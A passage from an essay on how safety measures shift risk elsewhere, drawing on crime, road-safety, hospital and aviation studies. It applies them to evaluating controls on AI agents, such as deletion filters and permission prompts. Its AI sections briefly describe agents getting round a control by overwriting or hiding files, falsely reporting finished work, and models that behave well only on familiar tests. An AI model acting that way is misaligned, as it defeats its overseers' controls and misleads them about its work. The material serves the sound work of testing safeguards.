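Crépon and colleagues could treat each town as a separate market because few French job seekers moved to find work. Streets within one city have no such boundaries, so *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) measured displacement in Bogotá by comparing streets at different distances from the nearest street with extra policing.

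The city chose 1,919 street segments with crime problems, each one block long from junction to junction. A lottery assigned 756 of them to eight months of extra police patrols and 201 to better lighting and cleaning, with 75 receiving both. Patrol time rose from about 92 minutes a day to 169, according to the working paper (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). The researchers then sorted the untreated streets into those within 250 metres of a treated street, those 250 to 500 metres away, and those further out. They found no clear spillover beyond 250 metres, so they could compare both the treated streets and their neighbours with the streets beyond that distance.

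A simple comparison of near and far streets would still have been unfair. Streets in the crowded centre have so many others around them that almost any lottery would put them close to a treated one, and they may have more crime to begin with. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each street by one divided by its chance of landing in its group. A street with an 80 per cent chance of being near a treated one gets a weight of 1.25 if it lands there, and a street with a 20 per cent chance gets a weight of 5.

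Neighbouring streets also tend to land in the same group. The experiment therefore effectively had dozens of clusters rather than thousands of independent streets, and the usual formulas would have made the results look too precise. The researchers instead simulated the lottery thousands of times, assuming the patrols and cleaning had no effect, and checked how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

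The best estimate was that the two measures prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime in the whole city rose by about 800, or 2 per cent. Property crimes rose by 990 and violent crimes fell by 177. The range of uncertainty around the total includes zero, so this isn't good evidence that the measures increased crime. It is much better evidence against a large benefit, because the published paper rules out a total reduction of more than 2 per cent.

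The spillover was about 900 extra crimes across some 78,000 nearby streets in eight months, or roughly one per 87 streets. Residents would not have noticed an increase that small, and a study of a few dozen streets could not have detected it.

Blattman and colleagues also checked for two possible measurement errors. Extra patrols might have drawn officers away from other streets, but each of those streets lost only about a minute of police time a day. The patrols might also have led more victims to report crimes, which would have hidden a real fall in crime. The researchers surveyed about 24,000 residents and found no sign that reporting had increased, although police records seemed to include only about a fifth of all crimes. A monitor on an AI agent may cause the same problem by revealing failures that nobody used to notice, so recorded failures could rise even if the agent made no more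 mistakes than before.

### What the reviews of crime prevention counted

The Bogotá result looks hard to reconcile with the 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers, in which 26 per cent of checks showed displacement and 27 per cent showed diffusion. Part of the difference comes from the review's method. Two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. They could record displacement without proof that the project had caused it, and could record none when a study was too small to detect it. The Center recommends the percentages only as a general guide.

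Most of the evaluations also looked only for crime that moved to nearby places. Only 5 per cent of the studies in the review looked for crime that moved to another time, and only 14 per cent of the checks were for crime that moved to other targets. These figures are weak evidence of how often either shift happens.

Later work mostly supports the main finding about places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a systematic review of 43 studies in areas larger than a crime hot spot, found that displacement was uncommon, though none of the studies assigned areas at random. Blattman and colleagues counted nine studies of hot spots policing with more than 15 comparison sites, of which six reported diffusion of benefits and three reported displacement. They noted that the typical study had fewer than 30 hot spots per group, and argued that the combined evidence could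 not rule out large harmful spillovers.

Many small studies would still have detected total displacement, but they could have missed small amounts of crime that spread widely.

### Applying the methods to AI agents

Unlike a criminologist, an evaluator of AI agents can reset an agent and its files to the same starting point, then run the same task with and without the control. The agent may still act differently each time, so the evaluator needs to run each task several times under both conditions.

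Before the first run, the evaluator should list the failures that could replace the one the control is meant to prevent. For a filter on the delete command, the list might include overwritten files, files moved where nobody will find them, full disks and false reports that the clean-up is finished. The evaluator should count each kind of failure separately and record the harm it does.

Evaluators have to list the failure modes they will test before they look for changes, because a long search is likely to find an apparent change by chance. If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests on failure modes that have not changed, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

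A plan can also lead researchers to dismiss displacement too quickly. Blattman and colleagues committed in advance to ignoring any spillover that failed a statistical test. The spillover in Bogotá narrowly passed, but they later criticised the rule because it could have made them discard an effect large enough to outweigh the direct benefit. It is safer to report the estimated size and uncertainty range of every listed change, whether or not it passes a test.

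Matched runs of a single agent can't show effects on other agents. To measure those effects, the evaluator can use the French design. She could set up 90 copies of a shared workspace and randomly assign each copy to have the filter on none, half or all of its agents. In the half-filtered copies, she would also choose at random which agents get it. The table shows results that would fit the opening example, in failures per 100 agents a week.

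| Agents with the filter | Wrong deletions, filtered agents | Wrong deletions, unfiltered agents | Crashes from a full disk, all agents | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Half | 6 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 6 | – | 3 | 9 |

The rise from 10 to 14 among the unfiltered agents is displacement. In the last row, no unfiltered agents are left to clear the disk, so the filtered agents have more crashes than when only half the agents had the filter, but the total still falls. A company that had tried the filter on half its agents could have concluded from the gap between 6 and 14 that it was a great success, or from the unchanged total that it was useless. Neither comparison would have shown the modest gain from giving the filter to every agent.

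A control may also work only on the cases its designers had in mind. If they built the filter around terminal commands, the evaluator should try it on an agent that deletes files through a web page or a program it wrote. She should test a safety-trained model on matched prompts that resemble the training data, since it can stop misbehaving on standard tests but still misbehave on those prompts. Tests should run long enough to catch effects that fade. The French job gains faded within a year, and a developer who reads every approval request in the first week may be skipping some by the tenth.

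To measure a control's overhead, the evaluator should count the tasks that succeed without the control and fail with it. She should count the tasks it rescues separately, because the two can cancel out and leave the overall success rate stable. She should also record computing costs and the time people spend on the control. The time between a prompt and a click is a poor measure of attention, because it includes lunch breaks and leaves out the time a person needs to get back to her own work. A better test is to randomly choose which developers get the prompts and compare how much work each group finishes in a month, including work that doesn't involve the agent.

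### How many runs a rare failure needs

Some of the failures that matter most are rare, and a short test may not produce any. Suppose an agent fails on a proportion p of its runs. The chance that it gets through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

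The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 runs with no failures, the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per cent. After 3,000 runs with no failures it is about 0.1 per cent, so a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day could still average one failure a day.

It takes far more runs to show that a control has reduced a rare failure than a common one. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 without the control and 1 in 2,000 with it. By the standard formula, an evaluator needs about 47,000 runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Displacement of a rare failure is just as hard to detect, so a test just big enough to show that a control works may be too small to show that it moved half the failures elsewhere.

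The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. An evaluator who repeats ten tasks 300 times each gets 3,000 runs but learns about only ten situations, much as the thousands of streets in Bogotá amounted to dozens of clusters.

She needs fewer runs if she uses tasks that tempt the agent to fail, but she then has to estimate how often such tasks come up. If an agent fails on 5 per cent of the tempting tasks, and 1 real task in 500 is like them, they account for 1 failure per 10,000 real tasks. The 1 in 500 is often a guess, and any error in it makes the answer wrong by the same proportion.

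### Putting harm and overhead together

Once she has the counts, the evaluator can combine them:

Net benefit = harm avoided − harm added elsewhere − overhead

Each kind of harm is the number of failures multiplied by the average damage per failure. If failures also fall elsewhere, the second term is negative, so subtracting it raises the net benefit. Leaving a term out can change the decision. For example, coaching jobseekers in France cost €585 more per person than the ordinary employment service. Crépon and colleagues calculated that €100,000 would have bought 9.7 extra jobs within eight months if there had been no displacement, but bought none once displacement was included.

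Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a month, and ten of those tasks end in a wrong deletion that costs £400 to repair. A permission prompt would prevent eight of the ten deletions but lead agents to overwrite five other files, at £200 each. Staff would spend 25 hours a month answering prompts, at £60 an hour, and ten tasks worth £30 each would fail because of a refusal or a delay.

Now suppose the company switches to a model that makes half as many wrong deletions and, with the prompt in place, overwrites half as many files. Approval requests are as frequent as before, so the overhead stays the same.

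| Per month | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | £3,200 | £1,600 |
| Harm added elsewhere | £1,000 | £500 |
| Overhead | £1,800 | £1,800 |
| Net benefit | £400 | −£700 |

The prompt is worth having with the old model but not with the better one, although it prevents 80 per cent of wrong deletions with both. The prompt breaks even at about eight wrong deletions a month. The total doesn't show who bears the losses, and the company might still reject the prompt for the old model if the overwritten files belonged to its customers.

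The averages can also leave out a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Suppose one wrong deletion in 500 destroys records that cost £100,000 to replace. That adds £200 to the average cost of a wrong deletion, which changes the prompt's net benefit with the better model from −£700 to +£100. Without the prompt, the company could expect such a loss about once every eight years. By the 3/n rule, it would have to see 1,500 wrong deletions without a disaster to rule out a rate that high. At five a month, that would take 25 years.

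## Statistical studies and trials from roads and hospitals

One company may have to wait decades for enough disasters to judge a control. Roads and hospitals produce evidence faster. About 40,000 people a year died in American traffic between 1983 and 1997, so researchers can detect even a change of a few per cent. Researchers in both fields have usually found that safety measures lose some of their benefit, but seldom all of it, and that the loss depends partly on how people introduce the measures.

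### Peltzman's estimate for American cars

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded dashboard (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such features. Peltzman suspected that drivers would offset this gain by taking more risks, partly endangering people outside the car.

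The rules covered the whole country at once, so Peltzman had no comparison group. He estimated how the death rate had moved with income, alcohol consumption, speed and other factors from 1947 to 1965, then projected what later rates would have been without the rules. The actual death rate was about the same as the projection. Fewer car occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. In the summary that LibreTexts quotes, Peltzman called the offset "virtually complete". He also reported that the extra pedestrian deaths appeared in the national figures over time but not when he compared places with one another.

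Peltzman's conclusion depends on how accurately he projected the number of deaths without the rules. If 50,000 people die in a year and the projection is also 50,000, the rules seem to have saved nobody. But if 60,000 people would actually have died without them, the rules saved 10,000. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found them unstable, with some variables chosen arbitrarily and important factors missing. The number of motorcycles on American roads was also growing quickly, so more riders would probably have died even if car drivers had behaved as before.

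Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for the type and age of vehicle, he found that cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Robertson estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives over the four years. He did not need a long projection because he compared old and new cars on the same roads, but owners of newer cars may have been more careful.

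Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, used time-series data, as Peltzman had. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Peltzman's finding of a complete offset therefore looks like a product of his particular equations, although this second study still found a partial one.

### Seat-belt laws

Drivers choose whether to wear a seat belt, and American states began to require it at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. States that had not yet passed a law could serve as a comparison group for those that had. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used these differences in timing to test for compensating behaviour in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

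They counted deaths inside and outside cars separately. A driver's belt has no direct effect on pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if belts cause more deaths among them, it must be because belted drivers take less care.

People may buckle up because their roads are dangerous, which could explain why places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. Cohen and Einav argue that some earlier researchers mistook this pattern for compensating behaviour. To avoid the same mistake, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only if they had stopped them for something else, raised it by about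 11.

On this comparison, a 10 per cent rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3 per cent. Deaths outside cars fell by 0.4 per cent, with a margin of error from a 2.8 per cent fall to a 2.0 per cent rise. That range is consistent with a small offsetting rise in deaths outside cars, but not with a large one. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, the same change would mean fewer than 300 additional deaths outside cars.

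In one version of their analysis, though, deaths outside cars rose by about 9 per cent after states passed primary laws. They could not explain the rise, which vanished when they changed the form of the equation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019, by which time another 21 states had upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws still cut occupant deaths, by 5 to 9 per cent, and the rise in deaths outside cars was no longer distinguishable from chance. However, when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, upgrades to primary enforcement were associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. A small offset therefore remains possible, though a few of the many versions they ran would suggest compensation by chance alone.

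Belts also saved fewer people than the government had expected. It had estimated that the same rise in belt use would save 5,536 lives a year, assuming that a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by about 45 per cent. Much of the evidence for figures of that size comes from crash records. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object that such records leave out every trip that ended safely.

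Suppose a group of unbelted drivers has 200 crashes, in which 20 drivers die. An equally large belted group drives less carefully and has 300 crashes, in which 15 die. Crash records show that 10 per cent of the unbelted drivers who crashed died, compared with 5 per cent of the belted ones, so belts seem to halve the danger. But total deaths fall by only a quarter, from 20 to 15, because the belted group crashes more often.

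Maheshri and Winston contrast crash-based estimates that seat belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 per cent with statewide estimates of around 10 per cent. The gap is narrower than it looks, because the larger figures measure the fall in one wearer's risk, while the smaller ones measure how a state's total deaths respond to a proportional rise in belt use. If half the population already wears belts and each belt cuts its wearer's risk by 45 per cent, a 10 per cent rise in use should cut deaths by 2.9 per cent. Cohen and Einav found a fall of 1.3 per cent, which by the same calculation corresponds to a reduction in risk of about 23 per cent for each new wearer.

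About half of the expected benefit is missing. If compensating behaviour explained all of that, f in Evans's formula would be about −0.5, but this is probably too pessimistic. Unbelted people in crash records tend to be riskier drivers in worse crashes, which inflates the 45 per cent figure even if belts don't change how anyone drives. Drivers who became careless enough to lose half the benefit should also have killed noticeably more pedestrians.

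Maheshri and Winston add that American road deaths fell by only about 2 per cent between 2000 and 2023, while seat-belt use rose from roughly 70 to 92 per cent. They see little else that could have hidden a larger benefit from belts. But people also started using smartphones while driving, and LibreTexts mentions phones as a suspected reason the death rate stopped falling.

### Anti-lock brakes

Evans expected drivers to respond to changes such as better brakes. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They worked very well on test tracks, and one forecast was that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

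In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cabs with or without anti-lock brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. The drivers had 747 accidents, and those with anti-lock brakes did no better overall than those without. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied the drivers' behavior, partly by sending observers who posed as passengers and did not know which brakes a cab had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more near-conflicts with other traffic.

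Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that the brakes changed how people drove, but it is weaker evidence that the change cancelled the brakes' whole safety benefit. If the two groups drove about equally far, chance alone could shift the comparison of 747 accidents by about 14 per cent either way, as much as the benefit the forecasters expected. The drivers were also professionals, who had plenty of time to learn what the brakes could do and a reason to hurry.

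*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a later study for the American road-safety agency that covers far more drivers, found that anti-lock brakes reduced the overall crash rate by 6 per cent in cars and 8 per cent in light trucks and vans. Their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fewer cars hit pedestrians, or other vehicles on wet roads, but more ran off the road. In Australia, the Monash University Accident Research Centre called the evidence for the brakes from real crashes "thin and equivocal".

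The crashes off the road are displacement, but they may not result from drivers taking more risks. A driver who panics, brakes hard and swerves will slide straight on if the wheels lock. With anti-lock brakes, the car follows the steering wheel, perhaps into a ditch. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. It suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use the brakes. If either explanation is right, the remedy is training or a change in design. A warning against overconfidence would help only if overconfidence were the cause.

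People who compete on speed have the most to gain from taking more risks when they are better protected. The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in which Pope and Tollison found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race went up. Ordinary road users gain less by taking risks, and a Flemish literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) found only that behaviour "sometimes" offsets the intended effect of a road-safety measure.

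### Limits on trainee doctors' hours

In hospitals, limiting doctors' hours exchanges one risk for another more directly. A doctor who has been awake all night is more likely to make a mistake, but if she goes home, a colleague who knows her patients less well takes over. The body that accredits American medical training programmes capped trainees' working week at 80 hours in 2003, and in 2011 it also limited first-year trainees to 16 hours at a stretch. Many surgeons feared that the extra handovers would do more harm than the fatigue.

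In the FIRST trial, reported in *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training*, Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 117 surgical programmes either to keep all the duty-hour rules or to drop those on maximum shift length and minimum rest between shifts. Both groups kept the 80-hour weekly limit. Among 138,691 patients, 9.0 per cent died or had a serious complication within 30 days under the full rules, compared with 9.1 per cent under the flexible ones.

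The trainees' survey answers show that the rules increased handovers at bad moments. Under the full rules, 46 per cent reported handing over a patient with an active problem, compared with 32 per cent under flexible hours. About 13 per cent had left or missed an operation because of the rules, compared with 7 per cent. Yet this disruption had no visible effect on how patients fared, either because it did little harm or because better-rested doctors made up for it.

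The iCOMPARE trial examined the same question in 63 general hospital medicine programmes. In *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules*, Silber and colleagues (2019) compared deaths within 30 days in the trial year with those in the year before. The death rate went from 12.6 to 12.5 per cent in programmes with flexible shifts and from 12.7 to 12.2 per cent in those with the full rules. They concluded that flexible shifts were "noninferior", meaning that any harm was smaller than a limit set in advance, in this case one percentage point. The upper end of the margin of error for the difference was 0.93 points, so the result is compatible with no harm but also with about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients.

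Neither trial shows much about fatigue, because the rules hardly changed how long people slept. *Sleep and Alertness in a Duty-Hour Flexibility Trial in Internal Medicine* (Basner and colleagues, 2019) monitored 398 first-year trainees in iCOMPARE. Those on flexible schedules averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day and those under the full rules 7.03, a difference of about 11 minutes. Because the 80-hour weekly limit applied to everyone, the trials mostly compared two ways to arrange the same amount of work.

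Two trials in intensive care changed the schedules more and had opposite results. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that eliminated the longest shifts for first-year trainees at a Boston hospital. The trainees made 100 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the new schedule and 136 on the old one. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trial in six children's intensive care units, where trainees made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the new schedule and 79 on the old one.

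Staffing may account for much of the contradiction. In Boston, four trainees shared work that three had done before. In the later trial, shorter shifts left each trainee with an average of 8.8 patients, up from 6.7. Errors rose in three of the six units, stayed about level in two and fell in one. The overall increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor. They made that adjustment after the fact, and busier units may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that shorter shifts at some hospitals reduced doctors' fatigue but overloaded them with patients.

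### Making the handover safer

Hospitals can also make the handover itself safer. The I-PASS programme gives trainees a fixed order for handing over a patient. They say how ill the patient is, summarise the case, list what needs to be done, and explain what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points back. Trainees learn the method in workshops, and senior staff watch them use it and give feedback.

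*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) covers 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the program, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after, though the hospitals had to spend time on training.

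The study had no comparison group, so some other change might have reduced errors. The rate of injuries that nobody could have prevented, which a better handover should not affect, barely changed (from 3.0 to 2.8 per 100 admissions), so a general improvement in patients' health is a less likely explanation. Errors fell clearly at only six of the nine hospitals. Where the method works, a hospital can shorten shifts with less added danger from handovers, an example of what Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior move.

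### Computerised prescribing in three children's hospitals

Computerised prescribing replaces handwritten orders, which a nurse or pharmacist may misread, and lets software check doses and drug combinations. It can also slow doctors down or pull them away from the patient. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han and colleagues (2005) studied children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialist care, many of whom needed treatment at once. In the 13 months before the hospital adopted computerised prescribing, 39 of 1,394 of these children died. In the five months after, 36 of 548 died, about 21 more than expected at the earlier rate.

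Two other children's hospitals saw no such rise. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro and colleagues, 2006) covers the Seattle hospital, which used the same commercial system as Pittsburgh. *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) covers the Stanford hospital.

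| Hospital | Patients studied | Death rate before | Death rate after | How the hospital introduced the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2.8% | 6.6% | Whole hospital within six days in 2002, without ready-made sets of orders for intensive care |
| Seattle | 2,533 children in intensive care | 4.2% | 3.5% | Sets of orders for intensive care prepared before the start |
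| Stanford | 97,495 discharges across the hospital | 1.0% | 0.7% | Commercial system adapted locally before its start in 2007 |

Doctors at the Pittsburgh hospital used to order drugs while a sick child was still on the way. Under the new system, they had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. An order that had taken a few seconds to write could now take a minute or two to enter, keeping a doctor at a screen while the child needed help. At the same time, the hospital moved drugs from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. That would have caused delays even with paper orders, so Han and colleagues could not tell how much of the harm came from the software.

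In a separate evaluation at the same hospital, *The Impact of Hospitalwide Computerized Physician Order Entry on Medical Errors in a Pediatric Hospital*, Upperman and colleagues (2005) found that harmful drug events fell from 0.05 to 0.03 per 1,000 doses. Computerized order entry was meant to reduce drug errors, and anyone who counted only those would have judged it a success and missed the deaths that Han and colleagues found.

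The three studies can't prove that preparation explains the whole difference, because each compared one hospital with its own past and they covered different kinds of patient. Pittsburgh's five months after the change were mostly winter, when many children have serious infections. Stanford's figures span more than eight years, during which other aspects of care could have improved. Seattle's numbers are also small, and are consistent with a rise in the death rate of up to about 0.7 percentage points, though that is far below the 3.8-point rise in Pittsburgh. Still, the Seattle result shows that the software doesn't always cause a large rise in deaths, and the delays in Pittsburgh plausibly explain how it might have contributed to one there.

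### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software can warn doctors about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, doctors dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings.

Many medication alerts are false positives, so a high override rate doesn't by itself mean that doctors are ignoring danger. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts over three years. Doctors overrode 53 per cent of them, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. By that measure, doctors wrongly dismissed roughly a quarter of all alerts. Reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12 per cent of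 those for patients with poor kidney function, so a hospital that wanted fewer interruptions could start by cutting allergy alerts.

Hospitals can respond to ignored alerts by making them harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia. The alert almost completely blocked them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Clinicians who received the alert gave up the order 57 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. The trial measured orders and delays but not bleeding, so nobody knows whether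 the alert left patients better off overall.

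## Accident investigations where a safety measure opened a new path to failure

The Philadelphia researchers noticed the delayed patients because they were already watching for harm. More often, people learn about a safety measure's side effects from an accident, which investigators then reconstruct, sometimes second by second. In the three accidents below, something engineers or regulators had done for safety contributed to the deaths.

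### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry, to keep hijackers from reaching the controls. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French investigators' final report on the Germanwings crash, recounts that an American team of designers, airlines and crew considered the doors' side effects and judged them small compared with the threat of intruders.

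The designers had allowed for a pilot who collapses while alone. Someone outside can enter an emergency code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocks the door for five seconds. But a hijacker might get hold of the code, so the pilot inside can move a switch to "lock", which overrides the code and disables the keypad for five minutes at a time. A conscious pilot can therefore keep everyone else out.

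On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona left the cockpit half an hour after take-off. Within about 30 seconds, the co-pilot, who had hidden a serious mental illness from his employer, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. Nearly four minutes later, someone requested entry using the keypad, and the co-pilot did not respond. The cockpit recorder picked up calls from the cabin, then knocking, then violent blows on the door. Ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

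The reinforced cockpit door on Germanwings 9525 removed a good chance of rescue. With an ordinary door, the captain would have had more than six minutes to break in and stop a steady descent on autopilot. He might still have failed. In 1999, before airlines fitted reinforced doors, an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit during a dive but could not overcome a co-pilot who kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died. BEA also lists a November 2013 crash that should have served as a warning. A captain of the Mozambican airline LAM, alone in the cockpit, set his aircraft to descend into the ground while someone knocked on the door, and 33 people died.

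Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA (2015), the European aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent precautions. When one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant usually waits in the cockpit and can open the door from the inside. BEA thought a second person might also discourage a suicidal pilot, but noted that pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them.

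In EASA's *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016), 165 of 268 respondents did not consider the rule effective and appropriate, while 81 did. EASA had selected the 268 from 3,784 replies so that individual pilots, who sent 86 per cent of them, would not outweigh everyone else. Respondents mentioned distraction, extra work for cabin crew and the danger of letting another person into the cockpit. These were opinions about what might go wrong, and an EASA task force that had already looked at countries where airlines had long followed the practice found no reports of incidents caused by it.

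In July 2016 EASA nevertheless let each airline decide whether to require a second person in the cockpit, provided it did a risk assessment. Transportation Today reported that Australia's regulator also gave up the practice because the second person could distract the pilot, accidentally hit a switch or be needed in the cabin.

In *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit, partly because of a 2024 Lufthansa incident and others in which a pilot was alone. It concluded from experience in the United States, China, Japan and parts of Europe that the practice has not created risks greater than the risk of a crew member being locked out of the cockpit. The recommendation is not binding, and it exempts some aircraft, including those without a spare cockpit seat.

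The rule therefore reduces the risk without eliminating it. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a study by outside consultants, notes that flight attendants undergo less rigorous medical checks than pilots and may not recognise or stop a dangerous act. BEA considered changes to the door, such as a fingerprint reader outside or a door placed behind the toilet. It recommended none of them because each would weaken security or add cost with little security benefit, and because it considered an attack from the cabin the greater threat.

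Nobody knows how many hijackings reinforced cockpit doors have prevented. The consultants rated the door's effect on safety as "high negative", but said that this had to be weighed against the door's success in keeping intruders out. On their checklist, they ticked the box for a documented history of accidents but not the one for robust evidence.

In at least one case, a locked cockpit door helped against a danger its designers had not planned for. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent in flight and walked out of the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the incoherent captain tried to use his code to get back in, passengers held him down, and the aircraft landed safely.

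### Two opposite instructions over Überlingen

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and an automatic on-board system, the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), is a backup in case they fail. It detects nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate orders, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend. German investigators described TCAS as a "last line of defence", according to FlightGlobal.

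On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide was responsible for keeping them apart. Its automatic conflict alert and main telephone line were out of service, and the controller had been trying to reach another airport on a reserve line. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he should have acted at least 90 seconds before the collision. He gave his first instruction, telling the Tupolev to descend, 44 seconds before it.

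At about the same time, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The cockpit transcript in the appendices to the German investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records the Tupolev crew's confusion. One of them said, "It says 'climb'," and another replied, "He is guiding us down." They followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

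Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision on its own. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev, descending as it did, would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do, and his own instruction was not an input to TCAS. Perrow described this kind of accident, in which safeguards interact in a way that nobody involved can see in time.

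The crews also lacked a common rule for choosing between the two. Albright (2012) notes that under American regulations, pilots were to follow TCAS, while the regulations of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets worldwide standards, did not address the conflict. National regulators and manufacturers interpreted the ICAO rules differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

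ICAO later changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and to tell the controller about it. TCAS takes priority because it coordinates its orders to the two aircraft, so it can protect both only if both crews obey. A company that puts an automated monitor and a human supervisor in charge of the same AI agent should likewise decide which takes priority before the two disagree.

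The new rule made the right response clear, but crews could still fail to follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A Swiss investigation, quoted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013), found that one crew had first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

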